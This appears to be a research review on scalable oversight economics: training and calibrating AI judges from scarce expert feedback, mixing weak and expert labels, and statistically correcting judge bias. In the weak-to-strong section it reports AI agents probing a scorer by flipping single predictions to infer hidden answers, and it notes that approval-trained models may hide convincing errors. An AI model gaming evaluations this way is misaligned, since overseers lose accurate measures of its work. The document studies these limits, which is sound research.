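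They tried the method in two settings. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. The "expert" in each setting was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it out of 100.

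Training directly on the expert's scores, with on the order of 100,000 judgements, raised the stories' average score by 39 points and the plans' by 18. Ye and Benton measured every other method by how much of this improvement it recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it needed:

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
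| AI judge with a rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| AI judge fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Better instructions alone gave disappointing results. For the stories, a rubric helped at first, but updating it in later rounds brought little further improvement. For the research plans, the rubric did no better than giving the AI judge the expert's original instructions. Showing the judge a few of the expert's critiques as examples mostly didn't help either. It recovered about 35% on the stories when each writing prompt had its own examples, but brought no improvement on the plans. The rubric runs used most of their expert judgements to detect over-optimisation and to choose between versions of the instructions.

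Fine-tuning, which changes the AI judge's parameters, worked much better but needed more data at the start. For the stories, a small amount of fine-tuning made the judge agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with thousands of examples. The smallest runs started with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 in each round.

The written feedback made a large difference. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model only on the expert's scores for the stories, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round, even though the reward model had as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. An AI judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that also learned from the scores. The critiques seem to have shown the judge why one story was better, which it would have had to infer from scores alone.

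The story experiments also gave direct evidence that labels become less useful as training changes the model. Ye and Benton took the AI judges from successive rounds and used each to train the original model again. The first-round judge, which had seen feedback only on the original model's stories, could not reproduce the full improvement, but the second- and third-round judges could. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories, and differences appeared only after several hundred steps of training, so an accuracy test at the start would have missed them.

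Ye and Benton found that showing the expert the stories on which the AI judge's own scores varied most did not make the judge agree better with the expert than showing randomly selected stories. Nor did showing the stories on which the judge disagreed most with the expert. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks.

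These results don't necessarily conflict with Google DeepMind's. Ye and Benton chose five or ten examples from a pool of about 100 to put into a judge's instructions. Two sets of instructions based on the same examples could differ more than the selection methods did. The DeepMind method made thousands of choices and updated its uncertainty estimates after every batch. Active learning may need that many choices to help, but neither study tested this.

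### What an AI expert leaves untested

Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a language model as the expert simplifies the problem. Opus 4.1's verdicts were noisy, with scores for the same story typically varying by four or five points, but they all came from one model with one set of instructions. A panel of human experts might give the AI judge contradictory critiques, and it is unclear what the judge would learn from them.

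An AI judge may also be better at imitating another language model than at imitating a person. In the research-plan setting, the judge and the expert were both Anthropic models and may already have shared many standards. The judge recovered 39% of the improvement there before it had seen any feedback. A human expert could care about things the judge doesn't tend to notice, and the savings in expert feedback could then be smaller.

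Human critiques may also be less useful than Opus's. Opus wrote a long, orderly critique of every output, however many it had already read. People get tired, skip points that seem obvious to them, and often can't fully explain why they dislike a piece of writing. Ye and Benton's finding that critiques work better than scores depends on the critiques containing the expert's real reasons.

The expert was also much more capable than the models it supervised. Ye and Benton intended this as a small-scale version of human experts training models weaker than themselves. The experiment provides little evidence about training a model that matches or exceeds its reviewers. The same expert supplied the feedback and measured the results, so a plan that Opus 4.5 rated highly but that would have failed in the laboratory counted as a success.

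The savings start from a large number of human judgements. Even the smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 written critiques. If each took as long as a GDPval review, they would take 5,450 hours and cost about $258,000, which is about a year's work for three experts before the first round of training. Few projects could pay for that in every field they cover, so they have a strong reason to replace some of the expert labels with cheaper ones.

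## How to divide a budget between cheap and expensive labels

A fixed sum of money can buy a few expert labels, many weak labels, or some of each. A weak label, such as one from a hurried crowd worker or an AI judge, is right more often than chance but still often wrong. It can also be many times cheaper than an expert label. In Popov and colleagues' study, a professional translator's review cost about 7.5 times as much as an untrained reviewer's. Grading a PaperBench attempt by hand cost about 18 times as much as using an AI judge.

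A model learns less from each additional label of either kind, but the value of weak labels falls sooner as spending rises. The same money buys many more of them, so the model soon learns most of what it can from them. Buying more weak labels also won't remove their systematic errors.

Suppose a model learning a yes-or-no task has these error rates after training on n labels of one kind:

- expert labels: 10% + 160%/√n
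- weak labels: 22% + 160%/√n

The fixed part is the error that remains however many labels the developer buys. If an expert label costs one unit and a weak label costs a tenth of a unit, the error rates are:

| Budget (units) | Expert labels only | Weak labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 35% |
| 64 | 30% | 28% |
| 256 | 20% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 15% | 24% |

With 16 units, the developer can afford so few expert labels that the trained model is about as accurate as guessing. Weak labels are the better purchase up to about 83 units. When the budget grows from 256 to 1,024 units, spending the extra money on expert labels reduces error by five points, while spending it on weak labels reduces error by less than two. A mixture may work better than either type alone, because the developer can buy weak labels until they stop helping much and spend the rest on expert labels.

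### Mallen and Belrose's experiment

Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on standard language tasks, such as science and common-sense questions, which they converted to yes-or-no form. They used the datasets' correct answers as expert labels, priced at one unit each. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, and were priced at a tenth of a unit each. They trained Llama-3, with eight billion parameters, first on the weak labels and then on expert labels for different examples. Each stage ended when Llama-3 stopped improving on a held-back set of labels, which also counted towards the budget.

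The price of the weak labels was an assumption. The small model that represents a cheap labeller had learned from 8,000 correct answers, which would have cost nearly twice the largest budget in the results below.

The table shows the most accurate mix at each budget, averaged over tasks. Mallen and Belrose give the share of labels that are weak. The purchases and the share of money follow from the prices, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

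| Budget (units) | Weak share of labels | Labels bought | Weak share of money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 170 weak | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 650 weak | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 expert | 47% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 420 weak, 980 expert | 4% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 4,097 expert | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of 257 units, nine labels in ten should be weak, but these account for just under half the spending. Nine weak labels and one expert label cost 1.9 units together, so the budget buys about 135 such sets.

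Mallen and Belrose divide budgets into three regimes:

- **Quantity-dominant**, up to about 64 units. The developer cannot afford enough weak labels to teach the model all that weak labels can, so all the money should go on them.
- **Mixed**, from about 256 to 1,000 units. The developer can buy enough weak labels but not enough expert ones. The weak labels bring the model most of the way, and the expert labels then improve it further.
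- **Quality-dominant**, above about 1,000 units. Expert labels alone are enough to train the model fully, and weak labels are a waste of money.

The boundaries are approximate. The best mix at 1,025 units still included some weak labels, although they took only 4% of the money.

The best mix is also uncertain because accuracy typically varied by one to three points between training runs. At 1,025 units, two variants of the method also reached 82% with weak labels making up nine-tenths of the total. So a developer may lose little accuracy by getting the split only roughly right.

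Better weak labels made the mixed regime less pronounced, because the model learned more from them alone. Their price had little effect on the overall pattern. At 65 units, adding two weakly labelled examples to each question's prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, apparently by making the task clearer. Label quality mattered a great deal in training but hardly at all in the prompt examples.

If each expert label cost $86, as a GDPval review did, the three largest budgets would come to about $22,000, $88,000 and $352,000. But the boundaries between regimes would probably differ for such work. The experiment covered only questions with two possible answers, and Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely these resemble tasks that challenge experts. They also could not study accuracy above 99%, which a safety check might need. Above that level, expert labels might matter more because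 they settle unusual cases, or less because the model already understands the task well.

### Whether larger models need fewer and better labels

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label in reinforcement learning, the best plan for early transformative models may be to buy far fewer labels than developers use now and spend much more on each. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility, and asked for research on how the trade-off changes with model size.

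Mallen and Belrose ran a small test of this with MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They again set the price of a weak label at a tenth of the price of an expert one, and 70.2% of the weak labels were correct.

- **Llama-3 8B:** 256 or even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out what the model knew.
- **Llama-3 70B:** the same numbers of expert labels brought out most of its knowledge.
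- **GPT-4o mini:** ten expert labels, the fewest OpenAI's training service would accept, were enough for 92% accuracy.

One plausible explanation is that a large model has already learned most of the answers from its original training data. It would then need labels only to learn what the task is, and a few accurate ones would be enough. In the experiment, weak labels were not worthwhile for GPT-4o mini at any budget tested.

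Mallen and Belrose call their results "weak evidence" that the mixed regime occurs at smaller budgets as models grow. GPT-4o mini had already received further training that could have made these questions easy for it, and OpenAI's service may have had its own optimisations. The experiment also used supervised training, whereas Shlegeris was asking about reinforcement learning. A reader of Shlegeris's post pointed to a study in which larger reinforcement-learning models needed less data, but that study involved several agents.

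A later result is consistent with this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The same easy labels worked better with the larger model. The classifier ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% with the 8B model. But the experiment didn't vary the number or price of the labels, so it doesn't show how a developer should divide a budget.

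### Training on weak labels alone

A developer may have no expert labels at all, either because they cost too much or because no person can judge the task reliably. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker labeller and then outperform it. At OpenAI, they trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

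share recovered = (student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − labeller's accuracy)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the labeller's answers is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the first student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

A student model can outperform its labeller because it may already be able to do the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels only have to bring out that ability, and some of the labeller's errors may be hard for the student to learn.

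On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. On chess puzzles, models trained this way recovered more than 40% of the gap when the labeller was only a little weaker than they were, but almost none of it with the weakest labellers.

Of the three kinds of task, reward modeling for ChatGPT is the closest to human approval, and the student did poorly on it. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

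Burns and colleagues also trained the student to be more confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest labeller and the strongest student. It helped less, or did harm, when the labeller and student were close in ability.

Another of their experiments helps explain why training on weak labels before expert ones is useful. A simple classifier trained with correct labels on the strong model's internal activity reached 72% accuracy. After the model was first trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, not far below the 82% from training the whole model on correct labels. Training on weak labels apparently made the right distinctions easier to find inside the model, even though many of those labels were wrong.

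Later work recovered far more of the gap, with serious qualifications. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods to predict preferences between chat responses, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding. But another of their leading methods, tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, improved performance by only half a point, which could have been chance.

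The 97% also depended on correct labels, although the student didn't train on any. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the scores, so they could choose methods that suited the test. Some worked out individual answers by changing one prediction and checking how the score changed. A developer with no expert labels couldn't run such a search, because they couldn't tell which methods worked.

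### Training on easy tasks to do hard ones

Accurate labels can be affordable if experts label only easy examples. A reviewer who can't reliably find bugs in a large program may be able to check a short one, and a model trained on those labels might judge large programs well. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

Burns and colleagues tested whether training models on easy problems improves their performance on harder ones. They used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on human players' attempts, and trained each model only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on puzzles above the cutoff, often up to ratings of 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties,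 but training on harder examples generally helped further.

A model trained on easy examples may also learn the wrong property from the labels. If the true statements in those examples are also the ones that experts agree with, the model could learn either truth or expert agreement. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use easy labels, and methods that use no labels, in cases where the model might learn something other than truth.

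In one test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem after the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two at random. Accuracy fell by over ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, probably because punctuation is less salient to models than a professor's opinion. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

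Combining easy labels with the unlabelled hard examples helped in some cases, but not reliably. The team did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so the results may not apply to the approach of Burns and colleagues. The results do show that a method can score well on standard tests and fail on real work. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because a developer without reliable labels for the hard task cannot check for it.

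### Sending only the doubtful cases to experts

A developer with a few expert labels also has to decide which examples they should cover. In uncertainty sampling, experts label the examples on which the model is closest to 50–50, so they have to wait until it has finished training on the weak labels. When Mallen and Belrose tried this, accuracy at a budget of 257 units rose from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs, and accuracy did not improve at larger budgets. Ye and Benton likewise found no benefit from choosing the stories on which their AI judge's scores varied most.

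Routing uses a similar idea to decide who labels each example. An AI labels the easy cases, and people label the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on conversations with a chatbot and on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the responses.
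3. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, the method reverses it automatically.
4. People label other pairs where the scores contradict the label or barely support it.
5. The reward model trains again on these human labels and on the AI labels most likely to be right, and the process repeats.

This made the labels about as accurate as full human labelling, with only 6–7% as many human labels. Models trained on these labels outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data. But the method relies on the language model having a basic understanding of the task, and summaries of Reddit posts are much easier to judge than specialised work.

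Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead trained a model to predict which combination of human and AI labels would produce the best reward model. They had both kinds of label for 10,000 examples. Reward models trained on the chosen mix scored 7–13% better on the RewardBench test than those trained on either kind of label alone. The advantage was 2–3% on other benchmarks, where the reward models picked the best of several responses. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

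Routing can also save money on AI labels. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a cheap reward model passed the comparisons it was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a more reliable but more expensive AI judge. This worked better than sending R1 the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain cases to people, but leaves that for future work.

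When several people label each example, a project can save money by skipping some of the repeat labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) reports that this cut costs by 35% on two image datasets. More than 99.9% of the majority verdicts stayed the same, though the majority may have been wrong.

### A guaranteed limit on errors

These routing results don't show how many wrong labels will remain on a new task, but *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for limiting their share. The project team chooses the largest share of wrong labels it will accept and how sure it wants to be of staying within that limit.

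Suppose an AI labels 10,000 outputs and ranks them by its confidence. It makes 60 errors on the 6,000 outputs it is most confident about, 180 on the next 3,000, and 400 on the last 1,000. If the project can accept errors in 2.5% of all labels, or 250, it can keep the AI's labels for the first 9,000 outputs, which contain 240 errors, and have experts label the last 1,000.

The project team doesn't know these numbers in advance, so experts first label a random sample. The method uses that sample to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the errors among the AI's more confident labels, and sets the cut-off based on that estimate. Because the estimate is cautious, experts will usually label somewhat more than the minimum.

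The limit holds even if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but the project then saves less. In an extreme case, the AI is confident but always wrong on one group of outputs, and unsure but always right on another. Without a correction, experts would label the whole second group and find no errors. To reduce this waste, Candès and colleagues use a small set of expert labels to measure the AI's accuracy within each group and correct its confidence. This requires a way of grouping outputs, such as by the subject of the question, that separates the two kinds.

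### When weak labels teach the same error

The most serious weakness of weak labels is that they may all be wrong in the same way. Burns and colleagues tested this by training students on labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error:

- When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When the errors came from a simpler model that the student could imitate perfectly, the student copied many of them and improved little.
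- When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student recovered from most of the random ones but did only about as well as the simpler model.

A model can average out noise in its labels, as a large panel of reviewers can, but it may learn systematic errors as if they were part of the task. In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their labellers' errors than smaller ones did. They warn that this may not hold for human errors, because language models learn from human writing and future ones may be very good at predicting what a person would get wrong.

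Adding expert labels afterwards may not correct a rare error. Suppose cheap reviewers always approve a certain kind of security hole, which occurs in 2% of outputs. In the best mix for a budget of 257 units, about 24 of the 1,220 cheap labels would train the model to accept the hole. On average, fewer than three of the 135 expert labels would train it to reject the hole, and there is a 7% chance that none would. If the hole occurs in 0.2% of outputs, that chance rises to 76%. Mallen and Belrose did not test this kind of error.

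Routing could miss the hole too. A model given 24 consistent labels may rate the hole acceptable with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling would send such outputs to experts only by chance. In Xu and colleagues' method, the reward model learns from the AI's own labels. If the AI makes the same mistake throughout, the scores will match the labels and no output will look doubtful. Candès and colleagues' method limits only the total error, so all the remaining errors could be of this kind.

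A developer can guard against this by having experts label a random sample of outputs, including ones that the model is confident about. About 150 random labels give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a hole that occurs in 2% of outputs. For a hole in 0.2% of outputs, the developer needs about 1,500 labels, which would cost $129,000 at $86 each. The experts also have to recognise the hole in the examples they label.

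## How to measure a model with few expert judgements

A developer may also need expert labels to find out how good a finished model is. Suppose experts judge a random sample of its outputs. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on the pass rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A developer needs about 1,070 judgements (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03²) to measure a pass rate near 50% to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. If each judgement takes an hour and costs $100, the total is about $107,000 and six months of full-time work for one expert. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples the cost to about $427,000.

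The formula assumes that every judgement concerns a different, randomly chosen task. It would give a margin of about two points for the 1,980 comparisons per model in GDPval's design, but those comparisons cover only 220 tasks. If a model does equally well or badly each time it attempts a task, the repeats add almost no information, and the margin for new tasks is nearly seven points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this uncertainty from the choice of tasks matters only if the developer wants to generalise beyond the tasks in the test.

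### Telling two similar models apart

Comparing two models takes more judgements than measuring one, because both pass rates are uncertain. Suppose the true difference is three percentage points, both models pass about half their tasks, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it. With separate tasks for each model, experts would have to judge about 4,360 outputs from each, at a total cost of $872,000.

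It is cheaper to give both models the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which is better, so the uncertainty comes only from tasks where the verdicts differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of tasks where the verdicts differ / number of tasks)

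For a three-point difference, this comes to:

| Tasks where the verdicts differ | Tasks needed | Expert judgements | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,181 | 4,362 | $436,000 |
| 12% | 1,047 | 2,094 | $209,000 |
| 6% | 524 | 1,048 | $105,000 |

A one-point difference would need nine times as many tasks at the same rate of disagreement.

Many tests are too small to rank the best models. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of them on average, so by a stricter version of the formula, the smallest gap the test can detect is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to differ by 34 points for the test to detect a gap, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

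### Why an AI judge's average is biased

An AI judge is much cheaper than an expert, but its average score is usually wrong, and grading more outputs does not fix it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain the error using two numbers: the share of good outputs that the judge passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails. If these are 90% and 70%, then:

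judge's pass rate = 0.9 × true pass rate + 0.3 × (1 − true pass rate)

A model with a true pass rate of 40% scores 54%, one at 75% scores 75%, and one at 90% scores 84%. The judge overrates the weakest model and underrates the strongest, which narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 30.

An AI judge can also rank models in the wrong order, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Models A and B also get those 80 questions right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on those 20 questions the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives A 15 marks and B only 5. Its totals are 95 for A and 85 for B, which puts the worse model first.

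Good agreement with people doesn't rule out this sort of error. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) analysed 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics. The average score from six AI judges agreed fairly well with the raters' (a weighted kappa of 0.66), yet a standard test on the AI scores showed a highly significant difference between topics. On a five-point scale, the judges had marked essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and on another 0.06 points too low.

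In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge makes few random errors, its small systematic errors are easier to detect in a statistical test and can be mistaken for a real difference.

### Correcting the judge with expert labels

A developer can measure the judge's error on a few outputs and subtract it from the judge's average over many. The experts' average equals the judge's average plus the average difference between their verdicts. The judge's average is cheap to estimate precisely, so the developer needs experts only for the difference:

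estimate = judge's mean over many outputs + mean of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) over the outputs that experts also labelled

This method is called prediction-powered inference. If the experts label a random sample, any bias in the judge's verdicts shifts the first term and, on average, shifts the second by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the developer doesn't need to know what causes the bias.

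Suppose experts and an AI judge both grade 500 randomly chosen outputs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 243 | 12 | 255 |
| **Expert fails** | 67 | 178 | 245 |
| **Total** | 310 | 190 | 500 |

The experts pass 51% and the judge passes 62%, so the mean difference is −11 points. The judge also grades 10,000 other outputs and passes 60% of them. The corrected estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

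The experts' 51% is unbiased too, but less precise. The judge passed slightly more of the labelled outputs than of the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better work than usual. Correcting for this reduces the margin of error from 4.4 points to 3.5.

The developer can do better by not relying fully on the judge:

estimate = experts' mean + w × (judge's mean over the other outputs − judge's mean over the labelled outputs)

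Setting w = 1 gives the first formula, and setting w = 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', and here it is about 0.69. The estimate becomes 51 + 0.69 × (60 − 62) = 49.6%, with a margin of 3.2 points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 940 expert labels for the same precision.

### How many labels the correction saves

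The saving depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', written ρ. The judge's verdicts can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the experts' verdicts, and the developer can average that part over as many outputs as the judge can grade. Only the remaining 1 − ρ² has to be averaged over the expert labels. With ample unlabelled outputs and the best weight:

expert labels needed = labels needed without a judge × (1 − ρ²)

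For a pass rate near 50% and a margin of three points, that gives:

| Correlation between judge and experts | Expert labels needed | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,067 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 971 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 544 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 203 | 81% |

A correlation of 0.7, as in the worked example, saves about half the labels. At $100 per label, that would reduce the cost from $107,000 to about $54,000, plus the cost of the judge.

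In practice, the number of outputs is limited. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many expert labels a study needs for a given number of AI verdicts. Suppose a study would need 200 expert labels without an AI judge, and ρ² is 0.7. The study needs at least 60 expert labels however many outputs the judge grades. It needs 65 with 2,000 AI verdicts, and 100 are enough with 400. The developer has to estimate ρ² from earlier data, and if that estimate is too high, the study will have too few expert labels.

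Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth using. Even at 0.4, the gain can be small. With 30 expert labels and 300 AI verdicts, the correction is worth about 17 extra expert labels.

### What can go wrong with the correction

The experts must label a random sample of the outputs that the developer wants to measure. If they label only the outputs that look interesting, the measured difference may not apply to the rest. Arawjo also warns against using the same outputs to adjust the judge's instructions and to calculate the correction. The judge would then agree with the experts more on those outputs than on others, and the correction would be too small.

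Reusing an old model's labels to correct a new model's score can cause a large error. The judge that passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones will pass 75% of the old model's outputs if 75% are good, so the correction is zero. If only 50% of the new model's outputs are good, the judge will pass 60%, and the old correction will leave the ten-point error in place.

Lee and colleagues recommend a different correction for this case:

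estimate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad outputs it fails − 1) / (share of good outputs it passes + share of bad outputs it fails − 1)

For the new model, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%, which is right. But the calculation assumes that the judge recognises the new model's bad outputs as reliably as the old model's. If the developer has trained the new model to win approval, its remaining errors may be more convincing, so fresh expert labels are safer.

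This method can also be less precise than using the human labels directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, it was less precise with all seven AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the method to help.

Both corrections rely on the experts' verdicts being right, so neither removes a mistake that the experts share. The narrower margin of error will then make the wrong figure look more certain.

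### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half the expert labels. They compare the share of the judge's verdicts that are right with the share of the model's outputs that are good. Their main result assumes that:

- both the true verdicts and the judge's verdicts are yes or no;
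- experts label a random sample;
- the estimate has to be unbiased;
- the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model.

Suppose a model produces 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. How much the judge helps depends on which 100 it gets wrong:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 100 good outputs | 0.44 | 44% |
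| Fails 50 good outputs and passes 50 bad ones | 0.20 | 20% |
| Passes all 100 bad outputs | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the judge passes every output. It is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are bad. A judge can therefore agree with experts often without reducing the number of expert judgements needed.

Even in the first row, which is the best case, half of the judge's rejections are mistaken. At least half are mistaken for any judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model. If the model produces 100 bad outputs, such a judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches 70 of the bad outputs, missing the other 30 accounts for 30 mistakes, so it must make at least 70 more by rejecting good outputs. It therefore rejects at least as many good outputs as bad ones.

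For a judge that does better than chance, ρ² is the product of two fractions:

ρ² = (r − f) / (1 − f) × (c − j) / (1 − j)

Here r is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, f is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, and j is the share of all outputs that it rejects. Since r is at most one half, so is the first fraction. The second is at most 1, so ρ² is at most one half. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method with the same data can be more precise than the weighted correction, so a different formula would not get around the limit.

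Their experiments usually found smaller savings. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the best judges of 2024 saved more than half the labels only when they judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' responses, GPT-4 saved less than half for every model. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it would still apply to newer models if both improved together.

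### What would escape the limit

A judge can save more labels if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save at most three-quarters of the labels, up from half. A strong model judging a weaker one can also save more labels, which is useful for developers who choose a cheaper model for everyday work.

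The theorem also doesn't always apply to hard tests. If a model passes only 30% of its tasks and the judge grades 85% of its outputs correctly, the judge counts as more accurate than the model for the theorem's purposes, even if it couldn't do the tasks itself.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using probabilities always saved more labels than using yes-or-no verdicts. The saving was just over half for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but under half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

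A developer can also ask experts about the outputs where their verdicts would add the most information, rather than sampling uniformly at random. The theorem still applies within any group of outputs from which experts label a random sample, so this approach works best when the judge is much more reliable on some groups than on others.

### Choosing which outputs experts should label

Kim considers 1,000 outputs, 500 of each of two types. The judge predicts experts' verdicts well for the first type (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly for the second (ρ² = 0.3). The plan that matches the precision of 200 expert labels with the fewest labels uses 33 on the first type and 61 on the second. Such plans needed up to 12.9% fewer labels than sampling both types at the same rate when the judge's reliability differed greatly between types, but little more than 2% fewer when it differed moderately.

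Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also decide how many outputs to grade in total, taking both prices into account. In the simpler version of their method, the AI judge grades everything and each output has the same chance of going to an expert. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best chance is:

√(judge's price / expert's price × e / (v − e))

Here e is the judge's error rate and v is the variance of the experts' verdicts, which is 0.25 for a pass rate of 50%. If the judge costs $1 per output, an expert costs $100, and the judge is wrong 15% of the time, the developer should send about 12% of outputs to experts. A budget of $10,000 would then buy about 755 AI verdicts and 92 expert labels, which together give an estimate about as precise as 142 expert labels would. Spending the whole budget on experts would buy only 100 labels.

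The active version sends an output to an expert more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it. To keep the estimate unbiased, it gives more weight to corrections on outputs that had a small chance of review. If an output had a one-in-ten chance, for example, its correction counts ten times. Every output keeps some chance of reaching an expert, so this method can catch errors that a model makes confidently, which routing labels for training can miss. But a single surprising verdict with a large weight can shift the estimate considerably.

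On Chatbot Arena data, the active method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five points. On a version of the data with only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%. However, the "expert" was Gemini 1.5 Flash and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the savings might be smaller with human experts. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also tuned the method beforehand on comparisons between other models.

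One test used human labels for whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document. Combining these labels with the judge's was still better than using human labels alone, but choosing outputs actively was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The judge's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. A developer with no related data also has to pay for some expert labels before the method can save any, and these tests used 200.

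Metric Match, the method of Unell and colleagues, answers a different question: how well an AI judge agrees with people. A developer might ask this before deciding whether to use the judge at all. The method works as follows:

1. The judge and several other AI models score every output.
2. A program draws 20 random sets of outputs, each small enough for people to label.
3. It keeps the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them over all outputs.
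4. People label that set, and the developer calculates the judge's agreement with them.

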